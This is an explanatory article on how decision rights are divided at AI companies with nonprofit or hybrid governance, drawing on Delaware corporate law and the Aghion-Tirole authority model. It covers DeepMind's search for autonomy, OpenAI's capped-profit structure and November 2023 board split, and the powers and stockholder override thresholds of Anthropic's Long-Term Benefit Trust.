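# Boards and decision rights at AI companies with nonprofit or hybrid governance

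## How authority is divided in companies, nonprofits and benefit corporations

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not give investors final control. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the board. Both arrangements reflect a worry that a company controlled only by investors might build or release something dangerous for profit. Each company therefore has a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put the mission ahead of their returns.

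A decision right is the recognised power to make, approve or block a particular kind of decision. It can come from a statute, a company's founding documents or a contract, and different people can hold the rights to different decisions. Six decisions matter most at a company that trains large AI models: dismissing the chief executive, releasing or withholding a finished model, halting the training of a new one, raising capital or selling the company, changing the mission, and stripping a mission guardian of its powers. If others can strip the guardian of its powers, they can end its say over the other five decisions.

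### An ordinary Delaware corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law is the starting point. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business under the direction of a board, unless the statute or the corporation's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Under the *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders elect directors every year, normally with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove directors between elections without giving a reason, though usually not at a company with staggered board terms.

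The board appoints officers, led by the chief executive, delegates most of the work to them, and can dismiss them. Delaware's statute has no specific provisions on AI models, so releasing one or halting its training is a business decision like any other. The board can make such decisions itself or delegate them to the chief executive, and stockholders do not vote on them.

Under Delaware law, a board has more freedom to issue shares than to change the company's purpose. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets the board decide when to issue new shares and at what price, up to the number the charter authorises. The *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter requires both the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve a sale of all or nearly all of the company's assets. Changing the company's purpose means amending its charter. Under the *Amendment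 of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must first resolve that the amendment is advisable, and a majority of the stock must then vote for it. If the board is unwilling, stockholders who want a new purpose must first replace the directors.

In a young company the stockholders are often a handful of investment firms. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms, which buy stakes in startups, usually ask for board seats along with preferred shares, and together they often hold most of the votes. Through the board they influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget and any sale of the company. If the business later struggles, new investors may demand to choose the board as a condition of investing.

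Directors hold these powers subject to fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, describes care as making informed decisions. Directors need only the information that is material to a decision, but they must read it critically. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and setting personal interests aside. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most directors have no conflicting interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. Courts usually intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence. A charter may also free directors from paying damages for lapses of care, but not for disloyalty.

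The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. This is sensible, since no board could check everything, but it lets a board meet its legal duty while depending almost entirely on the people it supervises.

Directors of a conventional corporation may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control*, 2026). A board that held back a lucrative AI model could defend the decision by arguing that releasing it risked lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Its defense would be weaker if it conceded that the decision would make stockholders poorer and the rest of the world safer.

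### A nonprofit without owners

A Delaware nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, but it may have members who elect its governing body. If it has no voting members, the directors choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman associate this practice with hospitals and other commercial nonprofits in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Directors still owe duties of care and loyalty, but in a charity the duty of loyalty extends to the charitable purpose.

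In a nonprofit with no voting members, the directors alone hold several rights that a stock corporation splits between directors and stockholders. A majority of the whole governing body can amend the charter, including its statement of purpose, unless the charter requires someone else's approval. A majority of the directors in office can dissolve the corporation. The board can therefore rewrite the mission as well as dismiss the chief executive, and no members or stockholders can vote the directors out for doing either. Investors cannot take control of the board by buying shares, but only outsiders such as a state attorney general can correct it.

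A nonprofit also has difficulty raising money. It has no shares to sell, so it depends on gifts, loans and its own income, and training large AI models costs far more than donors have usually given. But it can own or control a company that does sell shares, which is the basic hybrid design. Delaware law does not allow a nonprofit corporation to merge with a public benefit corporation instead.

### The public benefit corporation

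Stockholders elect the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC), as in an ordinary corporation, but the directors have a different duty. The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

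The statute assigns no weights to the three interests. When directors balance them, they satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so unreasonable that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Those interests create no duty to the people affected or to the intended beneficiaries, and only stockholders with large enough holdings may sue over the balance. The company must tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not tell the public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

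Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that traded on public markets or planned to by 2026. Yet no court had ruled directly on their directors' duties until July 29, 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the case involved a private PBC that needed capital. A special committee of its board negotiated a deal in which two existing investors, one of them with two nominees on the board, acquired convertible debt. Conversion would raise the investors' combined stake from about 25 percent of the stock to nearly 85 percent. Other current and former stockholders sued, arguing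 among other things that the committee had not properly tested the market for a better offer.

In a conventional corporation, directors who sell control of the company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, a rule that lawyers call Revlon after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this cannot be the sole aim of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). He applied the statute's protection for PBC directors and dismissed the claims. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility" when they act on an informed and disinterested basis. Simmerman was one of Anthropic's outside lawyers in the design of its trust, so she is not a neutral observer, but the conclusion follows closely from the statute's wording.

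That protection applies whether a board turns down the highest bidder for the sake of the mission or, after due thought, gives the mission little weight. In *Drakes Landing* it helped defeat a challenge to a deal that gave investors control. A PBC's board may therefore withhold a profitable model for the public's sake, but the balancing duty does not require it to, and stockholders who dislike the decision can elect other directors. They can also vote to end the company's PBC status. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of stockholders for a company to enter or leave PBC status, and gave dissenters appraisal rights, which let them have a court set the value of their shares. Cooley notes that the legislature removed both that year.

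### A share that elects directors and earns almost nothing

Besides changing what directors may consider, a company can use its stock to change who decides. Delaware law lets a charter create classes of shares with almost any mix of voting and economic rights. One class can have the right to elect one or more directors by itself, even if its claim on profits is tiny, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. For example, investors might own nearly all of a company's value but elect two of its five directors, while the holder of a few special shares elects the other three.

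Through those three directors, such a holder controls whatever the board decides by majority, including who serves as chief executive and whether to release a model, halt a training run or issue new shares. It has less control over decisions that also need a stockholder vote. The three directors can block a sale of the company's assets or a change of mission, because both need board approval, but they cannot force either through if holders of a majority of the stock oppose it. Abolishing the special class is harder than making an ordinary charter change, because an amendment that harms a class's rights normally needs that class's consent. A company can still include an override that lets stockholders remove or change the guardian's powers without its agreement. Anthropic's founding documents contain one, which its lawyers describe as a failsafe for stockholders.

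A trust can hold the special shares. An individual holder may die or change their mind, and giving the shares to an investor would defeat their purpose. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, permits them even when the aim is not charitable. Because there is no beneficiary to sue, the trust document can name an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to that aim, and can give the enforcer the exclusive right to go to court. The trustees vote the shares as any other holder would.

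Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that holds the company's Class T stock. After consulting the company, its trustees appoint their own successors, as a nonprofit's board does. Unlike such a board, the trust has essentially one power, which is to elect directors through its stock. The company remains free to sell shares to investors.

### Counting votes on a small board

In all of these structures, a few people make the final decisions by vote. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of all directors makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, the size of OpenAI's in November 2023 according to Fan and Nguyen, a motion needs four votes to pass if everyone attends and three if only four attend. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so a faction that wants to dismiss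 a chief executive who is also a director has to hold a meeting.

On a six-member board, a majority of four can be undone if one member changes their mind. If that happens before the vote, the count is three to three and the motion fails. If it happens afterwards, the decision stands for the moment, because with all six present a reversal would also need four votes. But the remaining three can no longer pass the decisions that have to follow, such as naming a successor or rejecting a compromise. A larger board would depend less on any single member, though it would not necessarily make better decisions.

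Committees allow even fewer directors to make a decision. A board may give a committee nearly all its powers, except the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that must go to stockholders. On a committee of four, three members make a quorum and two of those three can decide, unless the company's rules require more.

### Formal and real authority

A board can have the formal right to make every decision and still control few of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this mathematically, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, real authority comes from having information.

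The model has a principal with formal authority and a subordinate who looks for projects. A board and its management are among their examples. Several projects are possible, at most one can go ahead, and at the start they all look alike. Each side then spends effort on learning what the projects are worth. The board finds out with probability *E* and management with probability *e*; otherwise a side learns nothing at all. An informed board picks the project that it likes best, whatever management recommends. An uninformed board dares not choose by itself, because some projects are bad, so it approves the proposal of an informed management. If neither side knows anything, no project goes ahead. Management's proposal therefore prevails over an uninformed board with probability

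(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the board is informed in 20 percent of cases and management in 80 percent, so that *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8. Management has real authority, though not formal authority, when it is informed and the board is not. This happens in 64 percent of cases, since (1 − *E*) × *e* = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The board makes its own choice in 20 percent of cases. In the remaining 16 percent, neither is informed and nothing happens.

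The legal right to decide affects the outcome only when the board and management are both informed and want different things. Here the board is informed with probability 0.2 and management with probability 0.8, so both are informed in 16 percent of cases. If the board gave management the legal right, and neither side changed its effort, management's choice would prevail in 80 percent of cases instead of 64.

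A board loses less from being uninformed when its interests are closer to management's. Aghion and Tirole use *B* for the board's gain from its favourite project and *α* for the fraction of *B* that it can expect from management's favourite. Ignoring the cost of effort, the board's expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. With the same probabilities, this is about 0.78*B* when *α* = 0.9 and about 0.39*B* when *α* = 0.3. A board can therefore gain as much by choosing a chief executive who shares the mission as by working harder to inform itself.

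Studying harder takes more of the directors' time. In the model, it also leads management to put less effort into finding good projects, because management expects the board to overrule it more often. Overload and urgency lower *E* and shift real authority to management. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who first look at a matter when the papers arrive usually have to approve it.

A capable management whose aims differ somewhat from the board's may also prefer to keep the board uninformed. Let *β* be the benefit management expects when the board gets its way, as a fraction of what it would get from its own best outcome. The model implies that management gains from making the board's inquiries easier only if *β* is greater than *e*. At *e* = 0.8, management would volunteer information only if the board's favourite project gave it more than 80 percent of the benefit of its own favourite.

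An extension of the theoretical model helps distinguish withholding an AI model from halting its training. A board can require its approval before a project begins, or it can let management begin and keep the power to stop it. Stopping causes some loss, so the board will do it only when it expects the benefit to exceed that loss. A rule that no AI model is released without the board's approval is of the first type. A power to halt a training run is of the second, so a board that notices a moderate problem halfway through may rationally let the run continue.

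The model's principal is a single person, whereas a board has factions and majorities. In the model, information is also all or nothing, and interests always overlap enough that an uninformed board would rather approve a proposal than do nothing. That last assumption is doubtful when the proposal is to release a system that might cause grave harm. Aghion and Tirole relax it in a footnote: if one of the projects would hurt the principal, she can refuse approval until the subordinate has ruled that project out with evidence she can verify. An uninformed board's formal right would then still be useful, provided such evidence exists.

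In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, no one threatens to leave, because every decision leaves the subordinate at least as well off as having no project would. They point out that quitting becomes a natural part of the model once the principal's choice can seriously hurt the subordinate, and that bargaining power, or an organisation's wish to keep key people, may also determine whose choice prevails. A chief executive whom the staff would follow to another company has this kind of real authority even when the board is fully informed.

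## DeepMind's search for independence and OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2014 to 2023

DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, made the first notable attempt to keep an investor from controlling advanced AI. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In January 2014 they sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million, and Google agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board.

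### DeepMind under Google

The promise seems to have mattered to the sellers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board. He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations.

Neither company published the board's membership or powers. Tallinn described it as a neutral body that would oversee and advise DeepMind. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine of The Economist, that an agreement made before the sale gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. If so, the board had a major decision right but could not use it for years. In the meantime Google, as the owner, could set DeepMind's budget, choose its leaders and decide what to do with its technology.

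Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in January 2016 that the board had met and was mostly educating its members. A year later the company still refused to say who the members were or what they discussed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence to The Guardian, arguing that a body concerned with long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. But outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever changed a decision, because its work was secret.

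DeepMind was more open about a separate panel for its health projects. The panel first met in June 2016 and included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its members were to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, said the members would work without pay or contracts and could speak publicly. They could embarrass the company, but nothing in the announced plan let them stop a project. The panel closed after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health team.

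DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. One of their ideas was a legal form that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. British nonprofits often take the form of a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had become one, Google could not have replaced the directors by voting shares. The members would have chosen the directors, so control of the board would have depended on who the members were.

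Google called off the talks in 2021, and DeepMind told its staff in late April. Hassabis said on a video call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of the reviewers would therefore work for the company that wanted to profit from the research.

DeepMind had little leverage by then because Google already owned it and, as The Verge noted, was covering its large losses. The founders had more leverage before the sale, when they could still choose another buyer. They used it to secure the promise of a board, while Google kept the shares and control of the budget.

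Google later tied the laboratory more closely to its own business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort to keep up with competitors. When Hassabis stepped aside as head of the unit in August 2026, his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was to report to Google's chief executive, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026).

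### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

Google's purchase of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and did not want Google to control AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested to Musk that if nobody could prevent the development of AI, someone other than Google should develop it first. That December they launched OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Backers pledged $1 billion, though the nonprofit received far less.

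OpenAI's founders said that a nonprofit could pursue research for everyone's benefit without having to earn a financial return. The nonprofit also had no shares, so nobody could buy it as Google had bought DeepMind. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, stress that OpenAI inherited its self-appointing board from its start as a charity and did not design it to govern a company with investors. Investors who arrived later could not remove the directors.

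By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, more than they expected to raise in donations. They discussed creating a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. According to an account OpenAI published in 2024 along with emails from the time, Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. He wrote that his control would soon diminish as the company grew.

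In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with sole control of AGI, even if he did not intend it. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied that they should either leave and start something themselves or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. He later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018.

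OpenAI released these emails while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had reason to choose ones that helped its case. Still, they show that both sides would consider a for-profit company but disagreed over whether one person should be able to control it. The founders who remained then had to raise the money without giving an investor that control.

### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

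In April 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles called its Charter, which is separate from the certificate of incorporation that Delaware law calls a charter. OpenAI defined AGI in it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

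The most unusual commitment was that OpenAI would stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that developers close to AGI might compete so hard that they left no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

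Applying this rule required estimating a rival's chance of success and judging whether the rival was safe and well-intentioned. The Charter did not assign either judgement to an outsider, so both fell to OpenAI, whose staff would have to give up their own project if the rival met both conditions. Even if a rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could carry on if it considered that rival careless. This exception was reasonable, since helping a reckless developer would defeat the rule's purpose, but it also gave OpenAI a way to avoid its commitment.

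But another principle in OpenAI's Charter was that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how society handled AGI, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying there required computing power and highly paid researchers, and the people who paid for them would have something to lose if OpenAI stopped.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the commitment among the features that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) did not repeat it in *Our principles*. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

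Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. Altman did not explicitly withdraw that promise, and one could read the new passage as allowing for a joint pause. But the passage commits OpenAI to much less, since it includes neither a trigger nor a promise to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why he had left out the promise to step aside.

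### The capped-profit company

OpenAI created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 to address its shortage of money. In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business, and limited partners supply money or work and share in the returns. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) stated that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the partnership.

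OpenAI put a limit on what each limited partner could earn. For investors in the first round the cap was 100 times their investment, and any return beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million. The cap would take effect once that stake had returned

100 × $10 million = $1 billion

If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

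OpenAI introduced the cap to share the wealth from AGI widely and to avoid an incentive to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap suited the first aim better. An investor who put in $10 million would gain nothing more after receiving $1 billion, but until then would want higher profits as much as any other shareholder. A company could take serious risks long before its backers had made a hundred times their money. OpenAI did expect to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the investment became less risky.

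The cap's effectiveness also depended on the rules for changing it. Irpan (2020) asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* what would prevent OpenAI from raising the multiple from 100 to 1,000, given that it had already restructured once. In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate it would exceed 1,000 times the original investment within 13 years. OpenAI abolished the caps in its 2025 restructuring, before the increases could make much difference.

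Two further rules limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors and employees.

On a board of eight, up to three directors could hold stakes, which would leave at least five to vote on a payout. Irpan wondered whether wealthy directors in the minority might come to dominate the others anyway. The rules did not bar Altman from voting on payouts, because he held no equity directly, even though as chief executive he needed investors' money and the loyalty of employees who hoped to become rich. The rules on stakes in OpenAI also did not prevent a director from owning part of a competitor.

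Investors and employees had to accept all this in writing and agree that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. Their paperwork opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the mission came before profit and that the partnership might never make any. The general partner could also put all of the partnership's cash back into research. In a later version, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation, since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

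This warning gave OpenAI a strong answer to any investor who complained that the board had withheld a profitable model. It also reinforced the stop-and-assist commitment, because OpenAI had said it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. But the warning did not oblige investors to invest again, so the board was free to disappoint them only as long as the company did not need more of their money.

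### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and later committed billions more. It became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI and provided the computing power on which OpenAI trained its models. Microsoft's returns were capped, but OpenAI declined to disclose the level, according to Fortune (2019). Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI did not have to license any given technology and would refuse if doing so went against the mission.

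When 2023 began, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI but had no seat or vote on the nonprofit's board. Under the structure that OpenAI described publicly that year, the board alone determined when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. If the board declared that a new system was AGI, Microsoft would keep the models it had already licensed but would not get access to the new one.

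This gave the directors a decision right potentially worth huge sums. To exercise it, they would have had to apply the Charter's definition of AGI, which had no agreed test. Economists could argue for years over whether a system outperformed people at "most economically valuable work", and Microsoft had a strong reason to contest an early declaration.

OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to define AGI more precisely. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft's licence would therefore still have covered a system that could do most human work but had not yet shown it could earn that much. The directors would have had much less freedom to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI by their own reading of the Charter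 than OpenAI's public description implied.

Even without that condition, declaring AGI would have hurt OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft for money and computing power and would probably have needed more of both to run the new system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority to declare AGI, but Microsoft's bargaining power gave it some real authority over whether the board would do so.

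### From nine directors to six

When OpenAI created the partnership, its nonprofit board had eight members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; the technology executive Shivon Zilis; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the partnership's first investors.

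Karnofsky left in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined that year and brought the board to nine members. Three outsiders left in 2023. Hoffman stepped down in March to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, Zilis left the same month, and Hurd left in the summer as he ran for president.

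The board did not fill the three seats before November. When it had nine members, the six outsiders could outvote the three executives even if one outsider sided with the executives. Now it was split evenly between three executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), and neither group could appoint new directors without winning over someone from the other.

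Any four of the six directors could still dismiss the chief executive, remove other directors and choose their replacements. Because the nonprofit controlled the operating company, they could also withhold a model, halt its training or, under the Charter, merge the work into a rival's. Investors had no vote on any of these decisions.

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner used their board majority to dismiss Altman. The four directors could not keep the company running by themselves after that decision. They needed Microsoft's computers, new capital and several hundred employees, many of whom held stakes that would lose value if the business shrank.

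## Anthropic lets an outside trust elect directors, 2023

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2021. In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic announced a different way to protect its mission. A Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. Investors would keep a seat on the board, and stockholders could still change the arrangement if enough of them agreed.

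### Why the benefit corporation was not enough

Even with PBC status, Anthropic's directors would have a reason to favour stockholders, because stockholders would still choose them. Anthropic pointed out that companies also often pay directors in stock, which gives them another reason.

Anthropic argued for changing this because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over their terms, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. Anthropic expected AI to affect outsiders more than any earlier technology had, from threats to national security to great improvements in health, and thought that the law had not yet adapted.

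Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that a company earns more if it is early to market with the best model, but that its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it. He did not want Anthropic "railroaded" into a launch it was unsure about.

The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing some of the company's directors in 2023, so the earliest investors knew that they would not choose the whole board. In the meantime, the company and its lawyers looked for ways someone might defeat the structure, and turned the committee into a trust.

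### Five trustees and a special class of stock

In May 2023, at the close of its third main funding round, Anthropic created the Class T stock, through which the Trust elects directors. At the same time, it created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones.

The Trust was to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. The other three ran charities. Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the Trust, led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US.

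Trustees serve one-year terms and fill the trust's seats themselves. Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers, say the short terms are meant to make trustees reassess one another often. Trustees can drop a colleague who neglects the work, but they could also drop one who dissents.

The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would far exceed the benefit. It must also warn the trustees before certain major steps. From July 2024, for example, it had to give them five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes.

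The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. It promised the Trust a majority within four years but did not publish the milestones. According to charter wording that a reader later quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last step would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier.

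The Trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and to a third that November, two and a half years before the deadline, because the funding condition was met first. Counting back eight months, the board must have made its finding around March 2024. Investors had therefore brought forward the end of their own side's majority by investing so much so quickly. The basic division survived until the company's stock market listing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class T directors make up a majority of the board, and the stock carries no vote on general stockholder matters.

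### What the trustees could not decide

The trustees could choose directors, but the board and its managers still decided whether to withhold a model, halt a training run, dismiss the chief executive or issue shares. Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on long-term questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

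Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 rules for testing and securing more capable models, also gave the trustees an advisory role. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but made the decision itself.

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous, and the trustees have by now elected three of the five directors. The trustees can make their case to the board, where those three directors could outvote the other two. But the three must use their own judgement in balancing the interests that PBC law protects, and they may decide that the release is justified. The trustees could then remove them and elect others who might stop it.

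That would take time, and the release might come first. The Trust's influence over an urgent decision would therefore depend mostly on whom it had already put on the board. If the trustees had chosen directors with little interest in safety, or too little knowledge to question the managers, the Trust would have little influence even though it had elected a majority of the board.

### How stockholders could override the Trust

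Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the Trust or its rights. First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Otherwise, the trustees could have rewritten the rules with directors they had elected. Third, under the override, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

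Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, ordered the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the requirement in 2024. Its article *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a "Transfer Approval Threshold" that stockholders could meet in either of two ways.

Until November 2025, they needed either at least 75 percent of the general voting power or separate majorities of the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock sold in 2021, and all other voting preferred stock. From November 2025, they needed either 85 percent of the general voting power or at least 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, 50 percent of the Series A stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. The Trust's own votes and non-voting preferred stock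 did not count.

The real distribution of votes was not public, so this example uses an imaginary company with 100 votes. The founders hold 40, Series A investors 12 and other voting investors 28. Employees and others hold the remaining 20 as common stock.

| Votes needed for an override | Founders (40) | Series A (12) | Other preferred (28) | Other common (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
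| By class, until November 2025 | 21 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 43 |
| By class, from November 2025 | 30 | 6 | 21 | 0 | 57 |
| General vote, until November 2025 | any | any | any | any | 75 |
| General vote, from November 2025 | any | any | any | any | 85 |

Under the later rules, a proposal would pass with 57 votes (30 founder, 6 Series A and 21 other preferred), far below the general threshold of 85. Before November 2025, 43 votes would have been enough.

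If every founder sides with the trustees and everyone else wants to override them, the proposal gets 60 votes and fails by both routes, before or after the change. If founders with 11 votes object, the class route still fails under the later rules, because the other 29 founder votes are less than three-quarters of the founders' 40. But the general vote succeeds, with 89 in favour. Founders would need 16 votes to block both routes.

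In a company like this one, the rules protect the Trust well against investors who want faster profits, as long as the founders support the Trust. They protect it less if the founders side with the investors, which could easily happen if the Trust's directors tried to dismiss a founder who was a successful chief executive. That is one of the decisions where an independent majority would matter most.

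AI Lab Watch found that amending the charter's provisions on the Trust also required approval from at least 75 percent of the board, or four of five directors. When the Trust had elected only one director, the other four could approve an amendment themselves, but once it had filled three seats, an amendment would need votes from at least two of the directors it had elected.

But stockholders might not have to go through the charter, because the Trust has its own founding document, the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic did not publish. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found no provision for overriding the Trust in the version of the charter that Anthropic adopted shortly before its listing. Under that charter, stockholders could turn the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that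 any override must be in the Trust Agreement.

Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all use the same amendment process. If so, the 85 percent threshold probably applied to the Trust Agreement too. Outsiders could not check this, or find out whether amending that agreement also needed four directors.

### The case for a failsafe

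Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment and defended the override on that basis. Designers rarely get something this new right the first time, and the trustees choose their own successors, so without an override a serious flaw could last as long as they refused to fix it. The company expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. It raised the threshold over time because it expected to need fewer corrections later, when its technology would be more powerful and changing the rules more dangerous.

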